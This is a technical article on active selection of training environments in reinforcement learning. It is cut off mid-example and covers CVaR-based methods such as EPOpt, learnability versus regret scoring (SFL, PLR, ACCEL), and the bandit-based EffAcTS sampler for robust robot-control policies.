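# Active selection of training environments in reinforcement learning

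## Training on many simulated environments, and why most samples are discarded

Active selection of training environments is a family of reinforcement learning methods for deciding which versions of a simulator to run during training. It applies when one controller has to cope with many versions of the same task, such as controlling a walking robot whose exact weight nobody knows in advance, and when simulator runs take enough computation that it is worth doing fewer of them.

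Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ. It maps the current state, such as joint angles and velocities, to an action, such as motor torques. The simulator then produces a new state and a numerical reward. One complete run is called a trajectory, or rollout. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ at or slightly below 1. Training alternates between running the policy to collect a batch of trajectories and adjusting θ to make the actions in trajectories with higher returns more likely.

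A simulator only approximates the real machine, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, call this mismatch by its common name, the reality gap. One remedy is to train on a family of simulators. The environment parameter p is the number or vector that specifies one member of the family, for example a torso mass and a ground friction. The source distribution is a probability distribution over p that expresses which environments the policy should handle and how much each matters. The performance profile η(θ, p) is the expected return, as a function of p, of a policy with parameters θ. The policy does not observe p. Every training update changes θ and therefore the profile.

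Domain randomization is the basic version of this remedy. It repeatedly draws p at random, runs the policy and updates it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual form to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and latency, and their policy pushed objects with a real robot without further training.

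However, training over a broad range of environments can reduce performance on the target environment. In a simulated pendulum study, Rizvi and Tomar trained one policy over the full plausible range of mass and length and got an average return of −749 on the target pendulum (closer to zero is better). Training at parameters estimated from 50 measurement runs gave −337. The set-up favoured measurement, because only two parameters were unknown and the simulator could match the target exactly, but the result is still a reason to avoid randomizing over parameters that are easy to measure.

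### What an average return hides

The obvious objective is the average of η over the source distribution. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran, 2022) points out that this average can be close to its maximum even when performance drops sharply in some region of p.

In an example with ten equally likely environments, policy A has an expected return of 3,500 in nine of them and 500 in the tenth, where the robot falls over. Policy B has an expected return of 3,100 in all ten. Policy A has the higher average, 3,200 compared with 3,100, but a robot using it has a one in ten chance of falling over.

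Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction ε of environments, weighted by the source distribution. At ε = 0.1, policy A scores 500 and policy B scores 3,100. At ε = 0.2, policy A scores (500 + 3,500)/2 = 2,000. Setting ε = 1 gives the ordinary average, and shrinking ε towards zero approaches pure worst-case design. In symbols, CVaR is the expected value of η(θ, p) given that η(θ, p) ≤ q, where q is the ε-quantile of the profile. Many papers write α for ε, and some write "CVaR 0.9" for the worst 10%.

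Much of the risk-averse literature, including *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026), applies CVaR to the returns of individual trajectories, so the tail can include an unlucky run in an easy environment. Here, the worst-ε subset consists of the environments with the lowest expected returns. The two definitions agree when one run is enough to determine an environment's expected return, but it usually isn't when starting states are random and actions are noisy.

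### EPOpt

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned the CVaR objective into a procedure simple enough to become the standard comparison for later samplers. With the paper's settings, one iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw 240 parameter vectors independently from the source distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each of the 240 environments, for up to 1,000 time steps, and record the return.
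3. Compute the 10th percentile of the 240 returns (this is ε = 0.1).
4. Keep the trajectories at or below that percentile, which leaves 24, and drop the other 216.
5. Hand the 24 to an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm for one update of θ, then start again with the new policy.

Step 1 samples environments without using results from earlier iterations, and EPOpt selects trajectories only after simulating them all. EPOpt is therefore a case of passive ensemble sampling. It also only approximates its own objective, which ranks environments by expected return. Step 4 ranks single trajectories instead, so a lucky run in a hard environment can be discarded.

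For step 5, Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far one update can move the policy. Their baseline is also worth copying in any reimplementation. It is an estimate of the expected return, which the update compares with each trajectory's return, and they fitted it only to the retained trajectories. Without a baseline, performance fell quickly once ε dropped to 0.1, consistent with an earlier proof by Tamar and colleagues that the CVaR gradient is biased without one.

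The experiments used two simulated robots, a one-legged Hopper and a two-legged Half-Cheetah, both moving in a plane. Four physical parameters varied, each with a mean, a standard deviation and hard limits:

| Parameter | Hopper, limits | Hopper, mean (s.d.) | Half-Cheetah, limits | Half-Cheetah, mean (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3 to 9 | 6 (1.5) | 3 to 9 | 6 (1.5) |
| Joint inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 (0.25) | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.125 (0.04) |
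| Joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 (1) | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 (0.5) |
| Friction with the ground | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 (0.25) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 (0.1) |

In the simplest test, only the Hopper's torso mass changed. Policies trained with TRPO at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the robot fell when it tried to move forward. The EPOpt policy, trained on masses spread around 6, worked across almost the whole tested range. EPOpt also produced a policy that worked across a broad range of masses when training fixed the mass at 6 and varied only the other three parameters, though the range was narrower than when training varied mass too.

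The more informative numbers come from Hopper policies trained with different values of ε and tested on a grid of parameter combinations:

| Training | Mean return | S.d. | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model at the mean parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 (nothing dropped) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
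| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from training on varied environments, without any filter. The filter mainly improves the tail. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 more than doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by about 5%. Dropping half the data (ε = 0.5) gives a lower 10th percentile than dropping none (ε = 1). The large gain comes at the settings that discard the most data, so it is hard to avoid the waste by choosing a larger ε.

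EPOpt's second component adjusts the source distribution using data from the target machine. With a simulated Hopper as the target, 11 episodes of target data were enough for a good policy, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues report that learning from scratch on the target requires more than 20,000 trajectories.

### Why the filter cannot run from the start

The runs behind the second table used all 240 trajectories (ε = 1) for the first 100 of 200 iterations. The last 100 used the ε shown in the table. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that filtering from the beginning made learning unstable. Their explanation was that an update built on poor trajectories mostly pushes the policy away from what it just did, which hampers the early exploration that finds good behaviour.

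*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) later named this problem "blindness to success" and proved that it occurs. Its example is a maze with a short path past a spot where a guard may stand and demand a payment, and a longer, safe path. In a typical batch, the worst 5% of runs are those in which the agent met the guard or never reached the goal. A run that takes the safe path scores too high to be in that 5%, so the optimizer never receives it.

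The proof covers the case where the worst fraction β of returns are all identical and β is larger than the filter's ε. The update is then zero unless a batch happens to contain unusually few bad trajectories. With N trajectories per batch, the probability of getting unstuck within n updates is at most n·exp(−2N(β − ε)²). For a million updates, N = 400, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25, that is below one in ten million. Greenberg and colleagues start with all the data and lower ε gradually, whereas EPOpt switches to the smaller ε after a warm-up.

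EPOpt did less well in independent tests than in the original ones. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave plain and EPOpt training the same 15,000 episodes on six control tasks. With PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, and a feed-forward network, EPOpt raised the average success rate on environments like those in training from 70.57% to 85.15%. All of that gain came from the three tasks with continuous actions (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Pendulum), and on the other three EPOpt did worse than plain PPO. With A2C, a different algorithm, it mostly failed to learn anything, succeeding 7.68% of the time against 76.63% for plain A2C. Overall, they concluded that ordinary training on varied environments generalizes better than the specialized schemes.

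So EPOpt is better read as a historical reference point than as a recommended method, but its filter is still in use. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) describes a run that collected 100 trajectories per epoch and used only the worst 10 for the update, and in 2026 Luo and Delage still describe keeping only the worst trajectories as common practice.

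### Counting the discarded trajectories

At ε = 0.1, EPOpt simulates 240 trajectories per iteration and trains on 24 of them. The single-parameter Hopper experiment ran for 150 iterations, for a total of 36,000 trajectories and up to 36 million simulator steps. If EPOpt applied this filter in every iteration, it would discard 32,400 of those trajectories.

The warm-up lowers the share of trajectories discarded over a full training run. A 200-iteration run collects 48,000 trajectories and uses all 24,000 from the first half. From the second half, it uses 2,400 and discards 21,600, or 45% of all trajectories simulated. A Hopper trajectory ends when the robot falls, so the low-return trajectories that the filter keeps are mostly short. The share of simulator steps discarded while the filter is on is therefore probably above 90%.

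The dropped runs help locate the 10th percentile, since identifying the worst 24 environments requires some knowledge of the others. But that is very little information to get from 216 full simulations.

One response is to learn from the good runs instead of discarding them. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every trajectory but cap its return at C. They proved that the policy with the best average capped return is also the best by CVaR, provided C equals the ε-quantile of the optimal policy's returns. That quantile isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it during training. Luo and Delage get a similar benefit by adding a second objective that can use all the data. Both methods learn more from the trajectories they collect, but they still run the simulator in all the easy environments.

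Whether discarded samples matter depends on the simulator. He and Xu credit Isaac Gym, which moved physics and learning onto a single graphics processor around 2021, with speedups of two to three orders of magnitude. They cite a four-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, with thousands of copies running in parallel. When simulation is that fast, a discarded rollout is hardly worth preventing. Selection is therefore useful mainly when simulators are slow or hard to run in parallel.

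### Choosing where to run the simulator

Active learning is the study of learners that choose their own data. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, contrasted this with the usual treatment of the learner as "a passive recipient of data", and expected active learning to be most useful where data are expensive or difficult to obtain. They also distinguished it from filtering an existing data set, which is roughly what EPOpt does to each batch. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, described the hope that active learning can achieve greater accuracy with fewer labelled examples.

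The idea applies here because return depends on p in a way a model can learn. Suppose single runs at torso masses of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 each return about 3,300, while runs at 8 and 9 return 900 and 400. These seven runs are enough to guess that the return at 8.5 will also be low, without another two hundred runs. Narayanaswami and colleagues observe that passive methods don't use this dependence at all, and they use it in a two-phase loop. The first phase runs a few probe trajectories, solely to learn about the performance profile, and uses them to estimate η (their version picks the probes with a bandit algorithm). The second phase draws a large pool of candidates from the source distribution, scores them with the estimate without running the simulator, and then runs the policy only in the environments with the lowest predicted returns.

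Greenberg and colleagues worked out that if every trajectory came directly from the worst ε of the distribution, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most ε times its former value, which cancels the loss from filtering. A real sampler gains less because each probe gives one noisy return, the profile changes after every update, and it can vary in far more unexpected ways over four parameters than over one. To beat EPOpt at ε = 0.1 with the same 24 training trajectories, the search has to use fewer than 216 probes per iteration and still sample close to the true worst 10%.

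Training itself provides information in addition to probes, since every trajectory produces a parameter and a return. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed predicting difficulty with a lightweight model instead of evaluating exhaustively. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on past outcomes and focuses on its main weakness, that those outcomes come from the policy before its latest update.

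## Deciding which environments the learner needs

Before a sampler can predict which environments to run, its builder has to decide what makes an environment worth running. That takes a score, which turns the current policy and an environment parameter p into a number that is higher where training should help more. There are three main candidates:

- Low return, −η(θ, p). The environments with the highest scores make up the worst-ε subset.
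- Regret, η*(p) − η(θ, p), where η*(p) is the best expected return that any policy could get in environment p.
- Learnability, s(1 − s), where s is the policy's success rate in environment p. Papers usually write this as p(1 − p), but p already has another meaning here.

Learnability, s(1 − s), makes sense only for tasks that a run either completes or fails. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies it as expected improvement. In this reading, s is the chance that a run gives the policy a success to learn from, and 1 − s is how much the policy could still improve. The score peaks at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

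Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive up a ramp, with a return of 1 for reaching the top and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is then its success rate. Here are five invented ramps, with the rank under each score in brackets:

| Ramp | Success rate now | Best possible | Low return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.98 (5th) | 0.02 (4th) | 0.02 (4th) |
| Steep | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.55 (4th) | 0.45 (2nd) | 0.25 (1st) |
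| Icy, needs a run-up | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) | 0.05 (3rd) |
| Loose gravel, most attempts fail at random | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.30 (3rd) | 0.05 (3rd) | 0.21 (2nd) |
| Too steep for the motor | 0 | 0 | 0 (1st) | 0 (5th) | 0 (5th) |

Each score ranks a different environment first. Low return ranks the impossible ramp first. Regret ranks the icy one first, because the robot nearly always fails there and a better policy would nearly always succeed. Learnability ranks the steep ramp first, because the robot already succeeds there about half the time. It ranks the gravel second, even though the robot has almost nothing left to learn there, because the formula doesn't distinguish an inconsistent policy from a random environment. Rutherford and colleagues considered only deterministic environments, where this problem doesn't arise.

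The scores in the table can rank environments the same way. If the best possible return is the same in every environment, regret and low return give the same ranking. If the policy succeeds more than half the time in every environment, learnability gives that ranking too, because s(1 − s) falls as the success rate s rises above 0.5. So the choice of score matters most for environments where the policy usually fails.

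### Impossible environments

A sampler that scores by low return will choose an impossible environment whenever it finds one, however long the learner trains. If 5% of the source distribution is impossible, those environments make up half of the worst-ε subset at ε = 0.1 and all of it at ε = 0.05. If returns are either 0 or 1, all the impossible runs also have the same return. Greenberg and colleagues proved that a filtered update is usually zero in this situation, but here, unlike in their case, a better policy can't shrink the group of identical returns.

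How much impossible environments matter depends on the task. EPOpt's Hopper policy worked across almost the whole range of torso masses, so few of those environments could have been impossible. But in random mazes, walls often block every path to the goal. A path search can remove such mazes before scoring, but there is usually no equally quick test of whether a robot with a given mass and motor strength can walk.

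Regret avoids the problem in principle, because an impossible environment has a low η*(p) as well as a low η(θ, p). Most work on regret comes from unsupervised environment design, a field that treats training as a game between a policy and an adversary that chooses the policy's training environments. If the adversary maximizes regret and the game reaches equilibrium, no other policy has a lower maximum regret. However, computing η*(p) requires an optimal policy for each environment, and training one for every candidate would take far more computation than the sampler could save.

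Samplers therefore use approximations. The two most common rely on a value network V, which estimates the expected return from the current observation oₜ:

- Positive value loss, PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0), where Aₜ estimates how much better the run went after step t than V predicted.
- Maximum Monte Carlo, MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)), where R_max is the highest return so far in that environment.

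PVL is an odd stand-in for regret, since it is high when a run goes better than expected. MaxMC is more intuitive, but R_max isn't very informative until the learner has had at least one good run in the environment.

A sampler that maximizes regret can choose environments poorly even when the regret is exact. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the reward is 1 for finding it and −1 for going the wrong way. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays at 1 in both. Other mazes in the example have a regret of at most 0.9, so the sampler will neglect them even if the agent could still improve there. The same problem can arise with physical parameters, because the policy doesn't observe p. If a light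 robot and a heavy robot need opposite actions from the first step, some regret will remain in at least one of them. Learnability doesn't fix this, because a policy that guesses succeeds half the time in each T-maze, which gives the maximum score.

### What regret-based samplers choose in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the approximations pick useful environments. In their main task, JaxNav, a simulated wheeled robot crosses an 11 by 11 metre map using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 maps on which a trained policy's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, then ran the policy on these maps again and compared the scores. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that maps the robot had already mastered also got high scores. They suggest that this is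 because V is inaccurate when the robot sees so little of the map.

They also looked at the environments that each method stored for training. PLR stores high-scoring environments and trains on them again, and ACCEL adds randomly edited copies of them. The figures below are averages over training:

| Environments | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, scored by PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 |
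| Stored by PLR, scored by MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Stored by ACCEL, scored by PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Stored by ACCEL, scored by MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Random sample | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The regret-based methods spent most of their training on environments that the policy could already solve. In the random sample, the mean success rate was 0.69 and learnability was almost zero, which implies that the policy nearly always succeeded in about seven environments out of ten and nearly always failed in the other three. A low-return sampler with ε = 0.1 would have trained only on environments where the policy nearly always failed, with no way to separate the solvable ones from the impossible ones.

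The last row comes from their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). With the JaxNav settings, it works as follows.

1. Draw 5,000 random maps and run the current policy in each for 2,000 time steps.
2. Compute s(1 − s) for each map and keep the best 100.
3. Train on maps drawn from those 100 for 50 updates, then return to step 1.

To compare the policies, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 solvable environments, ran each policy ten times in each, and picked the α% in which it did worst. They then ran the policy again in those environments and reported the new success rate, because the first runs had been used to select the environments and would understate its success there. On JaxNav, all methods had similar average success, but SFL did better in the worst α% of environments over a wide range of α. On Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, the methods were close on hand-designed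 tests, and SFL again did better in the worst environments. SFL also beat PLR and plain random sampling on XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the task vary. Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both PLR and ACCEL, which suggests that the score accounts for at least part of SFL's advantage.

The shape of the score matters somewhat. Moving its peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better on JaxNav, and moving it to 0.99 worked badly. Giving the same score to every environment with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than s(1 − s) but still beat the regret-based methods.

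SFL does not save simulator runs, however. On JaxNav, roughly 60% of all simulation goes into the search, because each round of scoring takes 10 million time steps and the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million (256 parallel environments for 512 steps per update). This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run thousands of environments at once on a graphics processor. On Minigrid, scoring took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training. With a slow simulator, a builder would have to predict learnability instead of measuring it this way.

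### Later tests

Later work, such as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), adopted the learnability score because of these findings. Other results are less favourable to it. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) compared scores within a new training method that adjusts the sampling probabilities by gradient steps. On Minigrid, where they could compute regret, regret gave by far the best results in the worst environments. On XLand-Minigrid, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. This fits the view that regret is a good score but its approximations are poor.

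Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks without a clear success or failure, which include most robot control. The variance of returns is the natural replacement for s(1 − s), but they found that it can also be high in environments where the agent does very poorly. Their score is therefore σ_p · N(μ_p | μ, σ²), where μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in environment p. The second factor is a bell curve centred on μ, the average return over all environments, and it lowers the score of environments that are unusually hard or easy.

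Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added keys and locked doors to Minigrid. The agent can ignore them in most random mazes, but in a few it has to fetch the key first, and those are much harder. SFL did poorly here, possibly because learnability depends only on how a run ends. Their alternative gives a high score to runs in which V was high at some point but the outcome was then disappointing. PLR did much better with this score than with PVL or MaxMC. Since V can be too optimistic about impossible mazes, they set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved.

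That rule, like learnability, can exclude environments that are hard but possible. On the icy ramp above, with a success rate of 5%, ten runs contain no success about 60% of the time. A sampler would then treat the icy ramp like the ramp that is too steep for the motor. More runs would distinguish the two, but active selection is supposed to avoid those extra runs.

Training may also stall because of the learning algorithm rather than the score, so it is worth checking for other causes before replacing the score. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to environments with low learnability and low success rates, the opposite of the failure on JaxNav. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learned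 values improved PLR, SFL and ACCEL without any change to the scores. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that SFL kept improving on Kinetix for much longer when training used more parallel environments. Scoring more candidates was not enough by itself.

### Hard environments and unlucky runs

All three scores depend on expected values, whereas EPOpt's filter ranks single runs. Its training batch can therefore include runs that scored poorly by chance.

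Suppose a robot trains in 240 environments, 24 of them hard. It falls in 55% of runs in a hard environment and 5% of runs in an easy one. A run with a fall returns 500 and a run without one returns 3,500, so the expected return is 1,850 in the hard environments and 3,350 in the easy ones. One run in each environment produces 24 falls on average, 13.2 in hard environments and 10.8 in easy ones. If exactly 24 falls occur, EPOpt with ε = 0.1 keeps only those runs, since they are the 10% with the lowest returns. On average, about 45% of its batch then consists of unlucky runs in easy environments, and it discards 10.8 runs in which the robot stayed upright in a hard environment.

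A sampler that predicted expected return correctly would run the policy in the 24 hard environments and keep all 24 runs, about 13 falls and 11 successes, whereas EPOpt's batch in this example has only falls. The successes are valuable because a policy-gradient update compares good runs with bad ones.

Repeated runs are one way to estimate expected return. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) runs the policy several times in each environment, ranks environments by average return, and keeps all the runs from the worst ones, including the lucky runs. In the example above, five runs per environment and a threshold of two falls would select about 21 of the hard environments and 5 easy ones, but this takes 1,200 runs instead of 240. A predictive model can do some of this averaging using runs at nearby parameters, if return changes smoothly with p.

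Ranking environments also simplifies the mathematics. An update to the policy changes the probability of each trajectory, so the worst 10% of trajectories gains or loses members, and the CVaR gradient needs a term for this. The source distribution fixes the probability of each environment, so an update doesn't change it. Greenberg and colleagues (2023) used this to prove that the gradient is unbiased with any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy parameters, as long as CVaR refers to expected returns. Their setting is meta-learning, where the policy adapts to each task, but the argument doesn't rely on that. A builder who selects environments by expected return can therefore use a standard algorithm such as PPO, without the special baseline that EPOpt needs.

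### Choosing ε

Different parts of the tail improve at different values of ε. In the Hopper experiments by Rajeswaran and colleagues, the 25th percentile of returns was about 2,000 for ε between 0.5 and 1 and jumped to 3,114 at ε = 0.4, whereas the 10th percentile didn't jump until ε = 0.1 and was lower again at 0.05. This is only one task, but it suggests setting ε near the fraction of low-return environments that matters most to the builder, rather than as low as possible.

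A small ε also leaves a filter with little data, which can prevent learning. In Greenberg et al. (2023), a filtering method failed completely on several continuous control tasks, while a version that ran hard tasks more often and discarded nothing made the policies more robust.

An active sampler can keep the training batch the same size at any ε. To find 24 environments, it scores 240 candidates at ε = 0.1 and 480 at ε = 0.05. The scores are predictions, so the extra candidates need no simulation. The accuracy of the predictions then limits how small ε can be, since at ε = 0.05 the model has to separate the worst 5% of environments from the next 5%.

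Active selection may also reduce the early stalling that EPOpt had to avoid by starting with ε = 1. Narayanaswami and colleagues used ε = 0.1 with no warm-up, apart from adding some randomly chosen environments at the beginning. Their policies still learned, probably because the batches included successful runs in hard environments. Even so, keeping a warm-up available would be sensible for tasks where a new policy fails almost everywhere, because low return is then a poor guide to which environments are useful.

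### When failures are costly

Scoring environments by low return is most justified when a failure does serious harm. Greenberg et al. (2023) give the example of driving, where a car should be safe on every type of road, even if it is sometimes more cautious than necessary. They add that a product that works badly for 10% of its customers may put off everyone else, however well it works on average.

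Unlike learnability, low return also accounts for how bad a failure is. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in each of two buildings. When it fails in the first, it stops short of its goal and gets a return of 0. When it fails in the second, it falls down the stairs and gets −50. Learnability is 0.09 in both, but selecting for low return gives the second building much higher priority.

The usual objection is that the worst cases may be unavoidable. Greenberg and colleagues mention medical treatments in which some patients will die whatever the policy does, so maximizing the single worst outcome achieves nothing. CVaR with a moderate ε is less affected by this problem, but as the 5% example showed, the source distribution must still contain few impossible environments.

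If a builder can ensure that every environment is solvable, choosing environments by low return may sacrifice very little performance. Rutherford and colleagues tested an oracle that sampled only solvable environments and scored them by failure rate, 1 − s. When returns are either 0 or 1, this gives the same ranking as low return. The oracle was the only method to match SFL on JaxNav, but the same score performed poorly once they allowed impossible maps. For a robot with a few physical parameters, it therefore makes sense to restrict those parameters to ranges where the task is possible, then score environments by low expected return.

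## Finding the worst environments with a bandit

A sampler that selects environments with low expected return must first estimate that return. Narayanaswami and colleagues do this with a two-phase method called EffAcTS (Efficient Active Trajectory Sampling). They described it in a 2019 preprint, and the version published in 2022 adds a variant that reuses results from earlier iterations.

One iteration goes as follows.

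1. Run N_B probe trajectories with the current policy, choosing each environment in the light of the returns so far, and fit a function η̂(p) to the results.
2. Draw N_C/ε environment parameters from the source distribution, compute η̂ for each without simulating anything, and keep the N_C with the lowest predictions.
3. Run the current policy once in each of those N_C environments.
4. Update θ from these N_C trajectories alone, using a standard policy-gradient algorithm (TRPO in the experiments).

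Narayanaswami and colleagues call the first step LearnPerf and the second SelectParams. Either step can be replaced without changing the other. LearnPerf can be any method that predicts a return at every p, and SelectParams can target an objective other than CVaR. In the version they tested, LearnPerf is a linear bandit.

### Choosing tasks with a bandit

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. The aim is a high total reward, so a bandit algorithm has to divide its choices between arms that have given high rewards and arms it has rarely tried. To find hard environments, a builder can make each environment an arm and set the reward higher when the policy does worse.

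Ravindran, a co-author of both EPOpt and EffAcTS, had already worked on a sampler of this kind for separate tasks. In *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, Sharma, Jha and colleagues (2018) trained one network to play between 6 and 21 Atari games. After each episode, a bandit chose the next game. The bandit's reward was the network's shortfall in that game, m = (h − a)/h, where h is a target score from published work and a is the network's recent average score. Shortfalls shrink as the network trains, so the bandit gave less weight to old rewards.

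They measured success as the average fraction of the target score reached, counting any game above its target as 1. Choosing games uniformly at random gave between 0.26 and 0.40 on their seven sets of games. The bandit reached 0.51 to 0.94 on the six sets with 12 games or fewer, but only 0.38 on the set of 21, compared with 0.31 for uniform choice. A simpler rule, which picks each game with probability proportional to exp(m/τ) for a constant τ, did about as well as the bandit on most of the smaller sets and reached 0.61 on the largest. So most of the benefit seems to come from favouring games with a large shortfall, which doesn't require a bandit.

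The method needs target scores, which may not exist for a new task. Sharma and colleagues also tried starting from a rough target and doubling it whenever the network reached it. This gave 0.51 to 0.66 on the four sets they tested, still well above uniform choice.

Each game here is a separate arm, and a score in one game doesn't help predict the score in another. This works for 21 games, but torso mass is continuous, so random sampling will almost never draw the same mass twice. EffAcTS therefore needs a bandit that can generalize from one environment to its neighbours.

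### Linear bandits and Thompson sampling

A linear bandit assumes that an arm's reward is r = xᵀw + noise, where x is a list of numbers describing the arm (its features) and w is a list of unknown weights. All arms share the same w, so a result at one arm changes the predictions for the others.

In EffAcTS, the bandit's reward is the policy's return, negated and divided by 1,000, so it is highest where the policy does worst. The features are polynomial terms in the environment parameters. With a fourth-degree polynomial, one parameter p gives the features 1, p, p², p³ and p⁴, and two parameters give 15 features, including products such as p₁p₂. The predicted reward is linear in the weights but can be nonlinear in the parameters.

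After some probes with features xₛ and rewards rₛ, regularized least squares gives the estimate of the weights:

V = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ

ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ xₛrₛ

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that keeps the weights small while there is little data. Narayanaswami and colleagues used λ = 0.5. The matrix V grows in the directions of feature space that the probes have covered.

A bandit that always probed the environment with the highest predicted reward could get stuck on an early mistake. Thompson sampling avoids this by adding noise to the weights before each choice. EffAcTS follows the version in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* by Abeille and Lazaric (2016):

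w̃ = ŵ + β V^(−1/2) η

Here η is a random vector unrelated to the performance profile, for example one with independent standard normal entries, and β sets the size of the noise. The bandit then probes the arm with the highest xᵀw̃. The factor V^(−1/2) makes the noise largest in the directions that the probes have covered least, so the bandit explores most where its estimate is least certain.

An example with two features, 1 and z, shows the effect. Here z = (mass − 6)/3, which maps torso masses between 3 and 9 onto the range −1 to 1. If probes at masses 3, 6 and 9 return 3,300, 3,300 and 600, the rewards are −3.3, −3.3 and −0.6. With λ = 0.5, V has 3.5 and 2.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ŵ = (−2.06, 1.08). The positive slope means that heavier robots do worse, so without noise the next probe would be at mass 9. With β = 1, the noise makes the slope negative in about 4% of draws,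 and the bandit then probes mass 3 instead.

The size of β matters a great deal. Abeille and Lazaric's formula is

β = R·√(d·log(1 + t/λ) + 2·log(1/δ)) + √λ·S

where d is the number of features, t is the index of the current step, δ is a small error probability, S is an upper bound on the size of the true weights, and R bounds the noise in the rewards. Narayanaswami and colleagues report R = 5.0 and δ = 0.1 but give no value for S. Since they divide returns by 1,000, R = 5.0 allows for noise of about 5,000 in the return, which is more than a good Hopper run earns in total. In the example above, β would then be at least 15, and the slope would change sign in more than 45% of draws, which is close to choosing an end of the range by coin toss. Their plot of one iteration shows the probes settling quickly in the low-return region, so their code may scale the noise differently. Either way, anyone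 reimplementing the method should tune R instead of copying it.

Abeille and Lazaric's guarantee is about total reward and doesn't ensure that the fitted curve is accurate everywhere. They point out that playing one arm repeatedly gives a good estimate in that arm's direction and a poor one in all others. This partly helps EffAcTS, which needs accuracy mainly where returns are low. Narayanaswami and colleagues chose a linear bandit over Gaussian processes, a more flexible form of regression, partly because it finds that region quickly and partly because it is simpler and needs less computation. However, SelectParams compares predictions over the whole range, so if the curve is much too low at a mass the bandit has hardly probed, easy environments will end up in the training batch.

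### One iteration on the Hopper

Suppose the Hopper's torso mass is the only parameter that varies, and it is drawn from the same truncated normal distribution as in the EPOpt experiments (3 to 9, centred on 6). Let ε = 0.1 and N_B = N_C = 30. Suppose also that the current policy achieves a return of about 3,300 at masses up to 7.8, but above that the Hopper falls over and the return is about 600. Masses above 7.8 make up just under 10% of the source distribution, so they are almost exactly the worst-ε subset.

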